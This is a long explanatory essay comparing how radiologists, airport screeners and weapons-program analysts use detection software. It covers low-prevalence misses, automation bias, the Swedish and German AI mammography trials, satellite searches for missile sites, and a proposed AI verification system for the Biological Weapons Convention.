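# What mammography and baggage screening can and cannot tell us about machine-aided detection of weapons programs

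## The three tasks being compared

Screening means examining many cases, nearly all of them harmless, to find the few that are not. Radiologists do it when they read mammograms, which are breast X-rays, of women who mostly have no symptoms. Airport security officers do it when they X-ray bags. Intelligence analysts and arms-treaty inspectors do something similar when they look for signs of a secret nuclear, chemical or biological weapons program. In all three jobs, software now marks suspicious places in images or records, and a person decides how to interpret each mark. Radiologists call such software computer-aided detection.

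Psychologists have studied medical and airport screening for decades, often together, because both require people to find important targets that almost never appear (Wolfe, 2016, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). Three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, and screening misses 20 to 30 percent of cancers. Hardly any such figures exist for weapons monitoring. Whether the breast-screening figures can be used instead depends on how similar the jobs are, which is easiest to see by following one case through each.

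### One mammogram

A radiographer usually takes two X-ray views of each breast and sends them to a reading queue. A radiologist looks for lumps, specks of calcium or distorted tissue, and compares the images with the woman's earlier ones. Software may already have marked a few suspicious areas or scored the whole examination. In much of Europe, a second radiologist reads the same images (double reading).

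If the radiologist sees nothing suspicious, the woman is cleared and invited back in one to three years, depending on the country. If something looks wrong, the clinic recalls her for more X-ray views and often an ultrasound scan. Most recalled women are healthy. Some go on to a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue with a needle and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. The pathologist's diagnosis serves as ground truth because it does not depend on how the radiologist or the software classified the image.

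All-clear results are harder to check. Wolfe observes that a patient with a missed cancer may leave the clinic and the researcher may never learn of the error. Cancer registries, which collect the cancer diagnoses in a region, help find many of these errors. When a screening program matches a registry against its own records, it finds the women who were diagnosed soon after an all-clear. Radiologists can then review the old images to see whether the tumor was already visible. The process takes years and overlooks some slow-growing tumors, but it produces a count of misses.

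### One bag

An airport X-ray machine colors the contents of a bag by material, typically orange for organic matter and blue for metal. Newer machines build a three-dimensional image that the officer can rotate. Detection software measures properties such as density and draws a box around anything that could be an explosive. The officer has seconds to decide.

An officer who cannot explain an alarm, or who suspects something without one, sends the bag to a side table. A colleague opens it, using the X-ray image as a guide, and may swab the contents to test for traces of explosive. The cause is usually a bottle of water or a dense piece of food, and the passenger gets the bag back within minutes. If it is a gun, the officers call the police.

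The hand search serves the same purpose as the biopsy but is faster and cheaper. Airports have no equivalent of the registry, because nobody opens the bags that passed, and a traveler who discovers a forgotten pocketknife on the plane has little reason to report it. Airports learn about misses mainly by planting targets, for example by sending a tester through with a dummy bomb.

### One flag about a suspected weapons site

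Suppose software compares two satellite images of an industrial site, taken three months apart, and flags a new building with a cooling tower beside it. The tower is an indicator, an observable sign that makes a weapons program more likely without proving one. It might serve a reactor that makes plutonium for bombs, but because the technology is dual-use, it might equally serve a power station or a chemical plant.

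The flag reaches an analyst who has plenty of other work. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019), a research agenda for US intelligence analysis, breaks that work into steps. The analyst keeps a list of important questions, runs searches on them, filters the results, and judges how accurate and important each item is. Any find raises more questions than one person has time to pursue. For the cooling tower, those questions might include who owns the site, what the owner has been buying, what its engineers have published, and whether the older images show foundations.

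If those answers do not resolve the flag, someone asks for more information. An intelligence agency can order sharper images, intercept communications or question a human source. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safeguards are meant to confirm that nuclear material and facilities stay in peaceful use, can ask the government for an explanation. In many countries it can also request a visit and take swabs for traces of nuclear material. Both routes are slow, and the IAEA's requires the cooperation of the suspected state.

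The case ends with a report, which the analyst drafts, coordinates with colleagues, and defends through rounds of editing. The analyst also lists the sources so that others can trace the reasoning. The report gives a judgment in words, such as "probably", perhaps with a statement of how confident the analysts are. Policymakers may act on that judgment. Proof may arrive years later or never, and there is no registry for identifying the sites that the software missed.

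The National Academies also described how artificial intelligence could change these steps. A system would recommend items and learn from the analyst's ratings, connect analysts working on related problems, search for evidence for and against each hypothesis, and write the first draft of the report. In 2019 this was a research goal, and the committee thought that suitable autonomous systems might not yet exist. The language models of 2026 can do much of the searching and drafting, but that does not establish how often they are right about a weapons site.

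### Hits, misses and false alarms

Any yes-or-no search has four possible outcomes. The table shows the number of each for 10,000 mammograms. It uses a cancer rate of 4 in 1,000 and a miss rate of 25 percent, both within the ranges Wolfe gives, and assumes that radiologists recall one healthy woman in ten.

| | Cancer present | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist recalls the woman** | Hit: 30 | False alarm: 996 |
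| **Radiologist gives the all-clear** | Miss: 10 | Correct rejection: 8,964 |

Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the reader detects, here 30 out of 40, or 75 percent. Specificity is the share of target-free cases that the reader correctly passes, here 8,964 out of 9,960, or 90 percent. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all cases that contain a target, here 40 out of 10,000, or 0.4 percent. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from a single column of the table. They are not enough to calculate the share of alerts that are real (the positive predictive value), which also depends on the base rate.

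The criterion is the amount of evidence a person demands before saying that a target is present. In one model of mammography, every image carries some strength of evidence for cancer, the strengths for healthy and diseased breasts form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and the radiologist recalls every woman whose image falls above a cutoff. Under this model, the numbers in the table put the centers of the two curves about two standard deviations apart. If the radiologist raises the cutoff by half a standard deviation, false alarms drop from 996 to about 370, and hits drop from 30 to about 23. The radiologist can still distinguish healthy from diseased breasts as well as before, but demands more evidence before recalling a woman. People tend to raise their cutoff when targets are rare, which is the main cause of what psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

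Automation bias is a different failing, in which a person relies on what the machine flags, or doesn't flag, instead of checking. There is little evidence from weapons monitoring, but some of it concerns this bias. At Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, gave people visual search tasks and a simulated detection model whose accuracy ranged from 50 to 95 percent. Unaided, people got 79 percent right. With the model, their average accuracy rose as the model's did. But the more accurate the model was overall, the less often people corrected it on the images it got wrong. They were also less likely to notice a target that the model had missed than a false alarm. In safeguards, a missed target is the more serious error because it can mean undeclared nuclear work.

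It is less clear how far this applies to working analysts, because some of the tests used general tasks unrelated to safeguards, and in the comparison of experts with novices, the model's errors affected the novices more.

### What the software does, and who uses it

Weapons monitoring relies mainly on four kinds of algorithm. An object detector learns from labeled examples, say a few thousand cooling towers, then draws a box around anything similar in a new image and gives it a confidence score. Change detection lines up two images of the same place and marks the differences. It has to handle differences caused by shadows, snow and crops as well as by new buildings. Image retrieval turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. An analyst can submit a photograph of a centrifuge part and get back the closest matches from a very large collection. Language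 models pick out or summarize passages that seem relevant in open sources such as scientific papers, trade records and news in many languages.

Object detectors are the most similar to the software used in hospitals and airports, because they also report whether a target is present. A language model usually produces a paragraph, which can't be classed as a hit or a false alarm until someone decides what counts as a target, and for a weapons program that decision is a large part of the dispute.

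Intelligence agencies use such software in daily operations. The best-known American example is Maven, which began as a Pentagon project in 2017 and is partly under the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. It detects objects in satellite and drone imagery, and is good evidence that an agency can use object detection on a large scale. But its publicly described uses are mostly military, such as finding vehicles and possible targets, so it provides little evidence of how well any software finds a hidden weapons program. The National Academies wrote in 2019 that US agencies already used many kinds of tools to track security threats, but that description is too general to support any estimate of performance.

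For international safeguards the Sandia team listed five uses of computer vision:

- review of images from open sources
- retrieval of information across text and pictures
- monitoring of overhead imagery
- review of surveillance camera footage
- helping inspectors to locate themselves and find their way

Gastelum and colleagues described all five as under development in November 2022. Their slides are evidence only of research prototypes, but the field changes quickly, and the IAEA may have put some of the five into routine use since then.

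The 2025 and 2026 documents on biological weapons describe pilots and plans. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington, has applied machine learning to nuclear proliferation. In its response to the American proposal of September 2025, NTI recommended using AI to pick out signals of high-risk or illicit work related to bioweapons, and announced its own pilot project. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, likewise writes that AI could, among other things, scan open sources for hints of covert programs. A pilot can measure performance if its designers plan for that, but it is not yet a fielded system.

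### The American proposal for AI verification

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons, and almost every state has joined it. It has no inspectors. Lentzos (2025) wrote in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, delivered to a committee of the UN General Assembly, that the treaty still lacks a formal verification mechanism half a century after it took effect. Negotiators spent years on a protocol to supply one, but the United States rejected it in 2001. Fluegel reports that some specialists have come to doubt that verification is possible at all, because the equipment that makes a medicine can also make a weapon. AI's appeal is its speed and scale, and the Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that it could work through the data needed for verification faster than human analysts alone.

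On September 23, 2025, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust." Russia called the idea "brilliant." According to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the blog The Trench by someone who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and neither the White House nor the State Department published an accompanying plan.

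Little has followed. In October 2025 American diplomats repeated the offer twice at the UN, once as an invitation to join a United States "AI verification initiative" and once, more loosely, as a "suite" of modern tools for enforcement, verification and implementation (United States, 2025). The American delegation submitted no working paper on the system when the treaty's working group met in Geneva that December. Instead it held a lunchtime event on December 15, where Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno listed things that AI might help with: filling in the voluntary declarations that states exchange, flagging problematic research, watching supply chains, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph but did not link it to AI. When someone from a nongovernmental organization asked how anyone would prepare AI for verification and establish that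 it worked, the speakers sidestepped the question, according to The Trench.

The State Department organized another lunchtime event on February 12, 2026, with an industry panel on using AI for the convention, according to the meeting page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports on the August session, does not mention an American AI verification system, but it does record that the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the draft text on verification. Trump returned to the General Assembly on September 22, 2026. Al-Monitor's *Trump at UN* (2026) lists his main points, including American leadership over China in AI and his view that AI safety warnings are a hoax. The list does not include biological weapons, but it is short and could easily have left out a passing remark.

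The wider negotiation continues. Delegates have been drafting a mandate for a new group to discuss compliance and verification, and by the end of the August session they had agreed on almost all the sub-paragraphs about what the group might cover. They had five negotiating days left to finish the whole report, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Those days are December 7 to 11, 2026, according to the calendar in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. A conference of all the member states will take up the results in 2027. If governments eventually build an AI verification system, they will have to answer the question that went unanswered in Geneva. The closest large body of evidence comes from hospitals and airports.

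### Three views of the screening evidence

Some people think weapons monitoring should copy modern breast screening, where software can search every image first and people then judge what it finds. They see the medical trials as a guide to dividing the work between software and people, and to testing the result.

Another view is that people who search for rare things with a computer's help will miss targets and rely too much on the computer in much the same way whether they are looking for a tumor, a gun or a centrifuge hall, even if the computer itself performs differently on each task.

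The third view is that detecting a weapons program is a different kind of problem, with few past cases to learn from and a state that may be trying to mislead the observer. On this view, applying error rates from mammography and baggage screening to a suspected weapons site would give false reassurance.

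## The case for copying medical screening: machines search first, people judge

Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, complains in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that American analysts still search most satellite images by eye. Pierson wants the reverse: "Make machine-first detection the default—and manual scanning the exception." Software would search every image first, and analysts would need a reason to scan one by hand. People would still work out what a find means and what to do about it.

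Her main reason is the volume of imagery. Sensors now collect more in a day than Cold War agencies processed in a year, and no workforce can look at all of it. The argument is stronger for images that nobody opens, because without software they would not be searched at all. Even a program that misses half the sites in those images is better than no search, as long as analysts don't have to spend all their time checking its false alarms.

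Pierson's second reason is speed. In October 1962, photo interpreters found Soviet missiles in Cuba and gave the president thirteen days to act. She thinks the next crisis may allow thirteen hours. Speed matters less for detecting a secret weapons program, which usually takes years to build, although it could matter if a state were clearing out a building before inspectors arrived.

Pierson also says that machines triage more consistently than people, but gives no measurement. The claim is plausible, since software applies the same cutoff to the last image of the night as to the first. But its mistakes are consistent too, so software that misses one kind of building will tend to miss that kind everywhere.

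Radiology is her model for dividing the work. In her account, the most successful hospitals had software search the images first and kept doctors responsible for the diagnosis. She blames slow adoption on incentives, liability and professional habits, and she sees the same obstacles among imagery analysts, who earn respect for personal judgment and wonder how much of it will remain if machines search first. Her evidence from intelligence work comes from operational use in the Pentagon's Maven project, Chinese ship tracking and Israeli targeting. None of it includes error rates, so her case depends heavily on the medical results. Her proposal covers only imagery, not intercepted messages, trade records or human sources.

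### Analysis as diagnosis

The historian Walter Laqueur compared intelligence with medicine in his essay *The Question of Judgment* (1983), long before the software existed. Doctors and analysts both reason from incomplete signs to a condition they usually cannot observe directly, and both need judgment where no rule settles the case.

Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, thought medical diagnosis described intelligence analysis better than the mosaic many of his colleagues had in mind, in which an analyst collects small pieces until a picture appears. As he explained in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a doctor notes symptoms, thinks of illnesses that could explain them, and orders the tests that would tell those illnesses apart. On this account, more information helps only if it separates the hypotheses. A tenth photograph of a cooling tower adds almost nothing, but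 one showing whether power lines leave the site might help a good deal, because a power station needs them and a reactor built only to make plutonium does not.

In *Improving Intelligence Analysis by Looking to the Medical Profession* (2005), Stephen Marrin, a former CIA analyst, and Jonathan Clemente, a physician, argued that the analyst's task is closest to preventive medicine. A patient who comes in with chest pain has told the doctor that something is wrong, but an analyst often has to look for early signs of trouble where there may be none, as a doctor does when checking people who feel well. This makes the analyst's task similar to screening, though Marrin and Clemente also listed differences between the two jobs.

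These writers wrote about how people reason, and their argument doesn't require a machine to search first. But it fits Pierson's proposal, in which software would do the screening and analysts would handle each flag the way Heuer's doctor handles a symptom. The screening and the analysts' judgment need separate evidence, and nearly all the good evidence is about the screening.

### The Swedish trial

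The best evidence comes from MASAI, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, which enrolled nearly 106,000 women in southwest Sweden in 2021 and 2022. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how a computer randomly assigned each woman's examination to one of two routes after she had her X-rays. The standard route was double reading, in which two radiologists read each examination and the second could see what the first had decided.

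On the other route, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists looked at the images first without the marks and then with them. They had instructions to recall the riskiest 1 percent of women unless the alarm was obviously false.

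Among the first 80,000 women, screening with the software took 46,345 readings, 44 percent fewer than the 83,231 needed for standard screening. Radiologists recalled about 2 percent of women in each group. Of those recalled, 28 percent had cancer in the software group and 25 percent in the standard group. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, reports that in the full trial radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 with standard reading.

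Finding more cancers does not always help, because some tumors would never have harmed the woman. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software (82 cases) and 1.76 without it (93 cases).

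The researchers set out to show that the software route was at most 20 percent worse, and they did. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. Lund University's announcement of the results, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, reports "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. The count was lower, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

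Sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, and specificity was 98.5 percent on both routes. Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and the interval cancers, so if the interval rate had stayed at 1.76, the extra detections alone would have raised it to about 78 percent. Finding harmless tumors would raise it just as finding dangerous ones does. It is reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often suspected of being harmless. But as Sánchez points out, none of the MASAI analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

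This is strong evidence for using software to decide what a second person should check. It is weaker evidence for making manual search the exception, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

### The German study

A German study called PRAIM comes closer to Pierson's proposal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. The 119 radiologists at these sites could choose for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI. Two radiologists read every examination whether or not they used AI, and an examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used the viewer.

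The viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations, which came to 57 percent of the total, as "normal". It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5 percent. If a radiologist cleared one of these, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted a second look. The alert came only after the radiologist had committed to an opinion, which was meant to discourage simple deference to the machine.

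After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the viewer and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). Recalls were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the viewer and 38.3 without it. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses after a radiologist had first seen nothing suspicious. Radiologists, in turn, found 20 cancers among the roughly 155,000 examinations in the AI group that the software had tagged as normal.

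Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. The reading load would have fallen by 57 percent, while detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than in the control group and recalls 15 percent lower. This is almost exactly the workflow Pierson wants, and the trade looks good because the 20 cancers lost are a tenth of those gained through the safety net. But the result is calculated from past cases, and no clinic in the study worked that way.

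PRAIM's results are also more doubtful than MASAI's because the women were not randomly assigned. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to quickly get through the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. The researchers corrected for this, and their checks suggest that the correction worked, but the result depends heavily on it. Before adjustment, the two detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. Some of its authors work for Vara, which makes the software, and the paper has no results on interval cancers.

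In November 2026 England launched a larger trial, planned to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### The software that disappointed

Radiologists had reason to be wary of computer-aided detection. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first such program for mammograms in 1998, and American clinics adopted the software widely after Medicare began to pay extra for its use. Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied 43 facilities in three states, seven of which installed the software between 1998 and 2002. After installation, specificity at those seven fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84.0 percent, an increase that could have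 been due to chance. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20.

The software improved and clinics switched from film to digital images, so Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied its accuracy again in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, using more than 600,000 examinations from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3 percent with the software and 87.3 percent without it, and specificity was between 91 and 92 percent either way. Among radiologists who worked both with and without the software, sensitivity was lower with it.

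The biggest change since then is in how the software learns. Engineers of the older programs specified which features should count as suspicious, such as the shape and brightness of a speck, and the programs marked a great many harmless spots. Newer programs learn the features from examples. Transpara's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations. Their database included over 10,000 cancers, annotated using biopsy results. Some of the annotations were on earlier mammograms that showed a cancer radiologists had missed, so the program could learn from those cases too.

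The newer systems also interrupt radiologists less. In the Swedish trial, marks were available for only about 30 percent of examinations, a limit the researchers set to avoid distracting the radiologists and causing false alarms. The American studies tested whether marks on an image helped a radiologist read it, while the Swedish program also ranked whole examinations so that the clinic could focus its radiologists' time where cancer was most likely. This ranking can be quite useful even if the program's individual marks add little.

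Anyone who wants to copy medical screening should take this history into account. Early tests made the software look worthwhile, and the disappointing results emerged only when researchers compared working clinics. Fenton and colleagues published their comparison nine years after the first approval. Most published work on detecting military or nuclear sites from space still consists of tests on collected images.

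### The search for missile sites

Satellite image analysis also moved from hand-specified to learned features, and a group at the University of Missouri was early to test how this could help an analyst. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017), Marcum, Davis and colleagues searched about 88,640 square kilometers of southeastern China, an area slightly larger than Austria, for bases for missiles that shoot down aircraft. These missiles are conventional weapons, but the search is the nearest published parallel to the mammography results.

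The researchers began with an open-source list of missile sites around the world. Reviewers looked up each location in high-resolution imagery and kept the 2,570 they could recognize. A typical site has four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post, often with roads joining them and a ramp for a radar. The researchers trained a neural network on fewer than 100 Chinese examples. They then cut the images of the study area into about 19.6 million tiles, had the network score each tile, and grouped neighboring detections together. This produced a ranked list of about 2,100 candidate locations, covering 0.15 percent of the area.

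Four people with no experience of imagery analysis went through the list in a web browser. They took about 42 minutes on average, 81 times faster than a traditional visual search of an equivalent area, which implies that the traditional search would take about 57 hours. Accuracy was nearly the same for both methods, with an F1 score of about 90 percent. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and ignores correct rejections, which is appropriate when almost every tile is empty.

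According to the follow-up paper, *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020), the area has 16 known sites, so only about one candidate in 130 was real and people had to reject the rest. In the Swedish trial, more than one in four recalled women had cancer. The novices could cope with so many false candidates because a glance at a picture is enough to reject a fish farm or a traffic circle, whereas ruling out cancer can require a biopsy.

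Two of the 16 were newer sites found in the 2017 study. This is probably the most encouraging detail for Pierson's side, since a search that only rediscovers listed sites is of limited use. A better network later found all 16 with 354 candidates instead of 2,100. Cannaday and colleagues then had the software look for parts of a site, such as launch pads and launch vehicles, which removed more than 85 percent of the remaining errors without losing a site.

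The researchers could calculate these scores because they were looking for a known type of object in an area where they already knew the location of most examples. They had trained the network on dozens of similar sites, whose layout is visible from above and follows from the missiles' function. They checked the results against the list of known sites and the manual search, so a site missing from both that the network also missed would not have lowered any of the scores.

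The labels also came from looking at pictures. A single image often can't show whether a site is active, because crews move the launchers or put them under cover, so the reviewers accepted both active and inactive sites. A hit in this study therefore means that a place looks like a missile site, whether or not it had any missiles. The group also excluded 361 valid sites because their launch pads did not fit inside the network's viewing window. That was reasonable for an experiment, but it removed some of the less typical targets from the data.

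### What the view has to assume

The medical results can hold for weapons programs only if someone can show the software what to look for. Transpara's developers had thousands of cancers, and the Missouri group had close to a hundred Chinese missile sites. Secret nuclear weapons programs are few, and their facilities do not share a common layout. A centrifuge hall can look like any other large industrial building, and a biological weapons laboratory may look like any other laboratory. Supporters can reply that the software should instead learn to recognize parts of these facilities, such as cooling towers, ventilation stacks and double fences, because examples of those are plentiful. This would probably work, but the software would then find only indicators, most of them innocent. Pierson herself warns that models go out of date as adversaries change their equipment and camouflage.

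The view also assumes that help with detection leads to better judgments. Sánchez found that AI improved doctors' performance when the task was to spot something in an image or during a procedure. The review includes only one randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 percent. GPT-4 is several generations old and this was a single trial, so it is weak evidence of what models can do now. But it does show that doctors can have access to a model that diagnoses better than they do and gain almost nothing from it. Deciding what a cooling tower is for seems much closer to diagnosing the written cases than to reading a mammogram.

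Accuracy can also drop when software moves to a new place, even from one breast-screening program to another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review of work from 2015 to 2025, found a pooled average accuracy of about 0.89 for AI reading alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The plausible range for a new program, however, was 0.73 to 0.96, and the reviewers concluded that nobody should rely on the average without testing the software locally. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers who ran Google's mammography system on live cases at 12 British sites reset its cutoffs because the data had shifted.

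A clinic can run such a test because it has thousands of cases with known outcomes. An intelligence agency could run part of it by testing its software on nuclear facilities that governments have declared. This would be well worth doing and would catch gross failures, but it would not measure how well the software finds a facility that someone has tried to hide.

The hardest assumption concerns the images that the software passes over. Sweden could check its all-clears against later diagnoses, but weapons monitoring has no such record, and if manual scanning becomes the exception, hardly anyone will look at those images. Having analysts read a random sample of them would not solve the problem, because the targets are too rare. In the Chinese study area, a random 1 percent of the land would contain, on average, about a sixth of one missile site, even counting all 16 sites, including those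 the software had already found.

How much this matters depends on which images the software takes over. If no analyst would have looked at an image anyway, we are no worse off when the software misses a site in it. The risk is in the places that analysts now search by hand, because a machine-first rule would replace their search.

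## The case that human errors carry over

People who check the results of detection software, whatever it looks for, form expectations about the next image and decide how far to trust the software. If their mistakes come from these habits, the same mistakes should turn up in weapons monitoring, even though a program that finds tumors can't find a centrifuge hall.

Some researchers at Sandia National Laboratories expect human errors to carry over. In *Characterizing Human Performance*, Speed, Wheeler and colleagues (2021) list treaty inspectors among people whose work involves rare but serious threats, along with border and airport screeners, cybersecurity analysts and guards who respond to alarms. At American airports in 2018, for example, only about five in every million bags contained a gun. The researchers worry that long runs of false alarms teach such people to expect no threat.

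### People miss rare targets more often

In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search simulated baggage images and varied how often a target appeared. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that the volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

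One early objection was that the volunteers had simply pressed the wrong key. Someone who answers "no target" ninety-nine times in a row may do so again out of habit and notice the mistake a moment later. This does happen, but Kunar cites several experiments in which people still missed more of the rare targets after the researchers had removed such slips.

Newly trained airport screeners showed the same pattern when they looked at five sets of bags, of which only the fourth contained many guns, knives and bombs. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that they were better at spotting weapons in that set, and that some of the improvement lasted into the fifth, when weapons were rare again.

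How often each kind of target appears also seems to matter. Mitroff and a colleague used data from a video game in which players search X-rayed bags for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, when an item appeared more than 1 percent of the time, players found it in 92 percent of cases. They found the 30 rarest items, which each appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, in only 27 percent. Mitroff points out that any one sign of breast cancer can be ten times rarer than breast cancer itself. The same goes for weapons programs, where an analyst may see cooling towers every week but a certain kind of ventilation stack only once in a career.

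### The test with working radiologists

Because volunteers and game players have little at stake, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested specialists during their normal work. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, 50 with a cancer and 50 without, to an American hospital's reading queue under invented names. The cases arrived so slowly that cancers made up only about 1 percent of what the 14 radiologists read, compared with 0.3 percent normally. Each case went to one radiologist. Months later, six of the 14 each read all 100 cases in about three hours, knowing that it was a test.

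The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30 percent) in the clinic and 12 percent of the same cancers in the test session. All six test readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader.

The clinic and the test session differed in more than prevalence, so something else could have caused the extra misses. Evans and colleagues doubt that it was motivation, which should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They also explain why nobody can run a study that varies only prevalence. Radiologists would notice at once if half of their clinic patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1 percent prevalence would need thousands of normal mammograms.

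Radiologists recalled 27 percent of the healthy women in the test session and 20 percent in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. In the model with two bell curves, a criterion strict enough to explain the extra misses in the clinic would have cut these false alarms to about 10 percent. With only 50 healthy cases, the gap between that and the observed 20 percent may well be noise, but it might also mean that the radiologists searched less thoroughly in the clinic, besides demanding more evidence.

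### Deciding and giving up

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that the prevalence of targets affects two decisions. Someone searching an image attends to one item after another and uses a criterion to decide whether each is the target. If no item meets the criterion, a quitting threshold determines when the person gives up. In their experiment, both the criterion and the time people took to declare an image empty varied with prevalence, but the time they took to find a target that was present did not.

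Eye-tracking experiments support the idea of a separate quitting threshold. People look at fewer of the objects in each image when targets are rarer, according to the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

A strict criterion and a search that ends too early need different fixes. An analyst with a strict criterion might look at a new building beside a reactor and decide that it is probably a warehouse. An analyst who gives up early never looks at that corner of the image. Telling analysts to report anything doubtful would help the first analyst but not the second, who never saw the building.

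A stricter criterion is often sensible, which may be why it is so hard to train away. Suppose the two bell curves are two standard deviations apart, and a person wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally. When half the images contain a target, the best cutoff is midway between the curves, and the person misses 16 percent of the targets. When one image in a hundred contains a target, the best cutoff is 2.3 standard deviations higher, and the person misses 90 percent. The volunteers of 2005 shifted much less than that. But missing a cancer or an enrichment plant is much worse than a false alarm, so even a modest shift in that direction does harm.

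*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), a very large effect for a psychology experiment. Their ability to distinguish targets from other things hardly changed. The results did not differ reliably between professionals and novices, or between searches of medical images and searches of simulated bags. This is probably the best evidence that people in general have this weakness, not just those in one job.

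The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which often means that some disappointing results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results came with enough data to include. The effect was larger when people received feedback after every image, which analysts hardly ever do. Most of the experiments set prevalence between 2 and 5 percent, and few went below 1 percent, so applying the results to weapons monitoring means extrapolating.

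Another reason for caution is that the criterion seems to depend on how common people *expect* targets to be. An analyst assigned to a country that has cheated before may expect to find something, and so may not behave like a radiologist who expects a healthy patient. The low-prevalence effect is a more obvious danger in routine work, such as reviewing months of surveillance footage from a facility where nothing has ever gone wrong.

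Few remedies are known. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including forcing people to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that increased the detection of rare targets was showing people short bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback. It also increased false alarms.

### When software marks the wrong place, or nothing

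People search differently once they have software to help them, which may keep it from remedying the errors they make through boredom or by stopping halfway through an image, even though the software itself is prone to neither.

Kunar's experiments isolate this change. In one of them, 20 people with no medical training each searched 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer that Kunar had added by image editing. Red boxes stood in for the software's marks. Of the 100 mammograms with a cancer, 60 had a box in the right place, 20 had one in the wrong place, and 20 had none. A quarter of the healthy mammograms also had a box. In earlier experiments of this kind, Kunar and colleagues had found that correct boxes helped people find cancers. But when the box was missing or in the wrong place, people missed far more cancers than they did with no software at all, an effect Kunar calls over-reliance.

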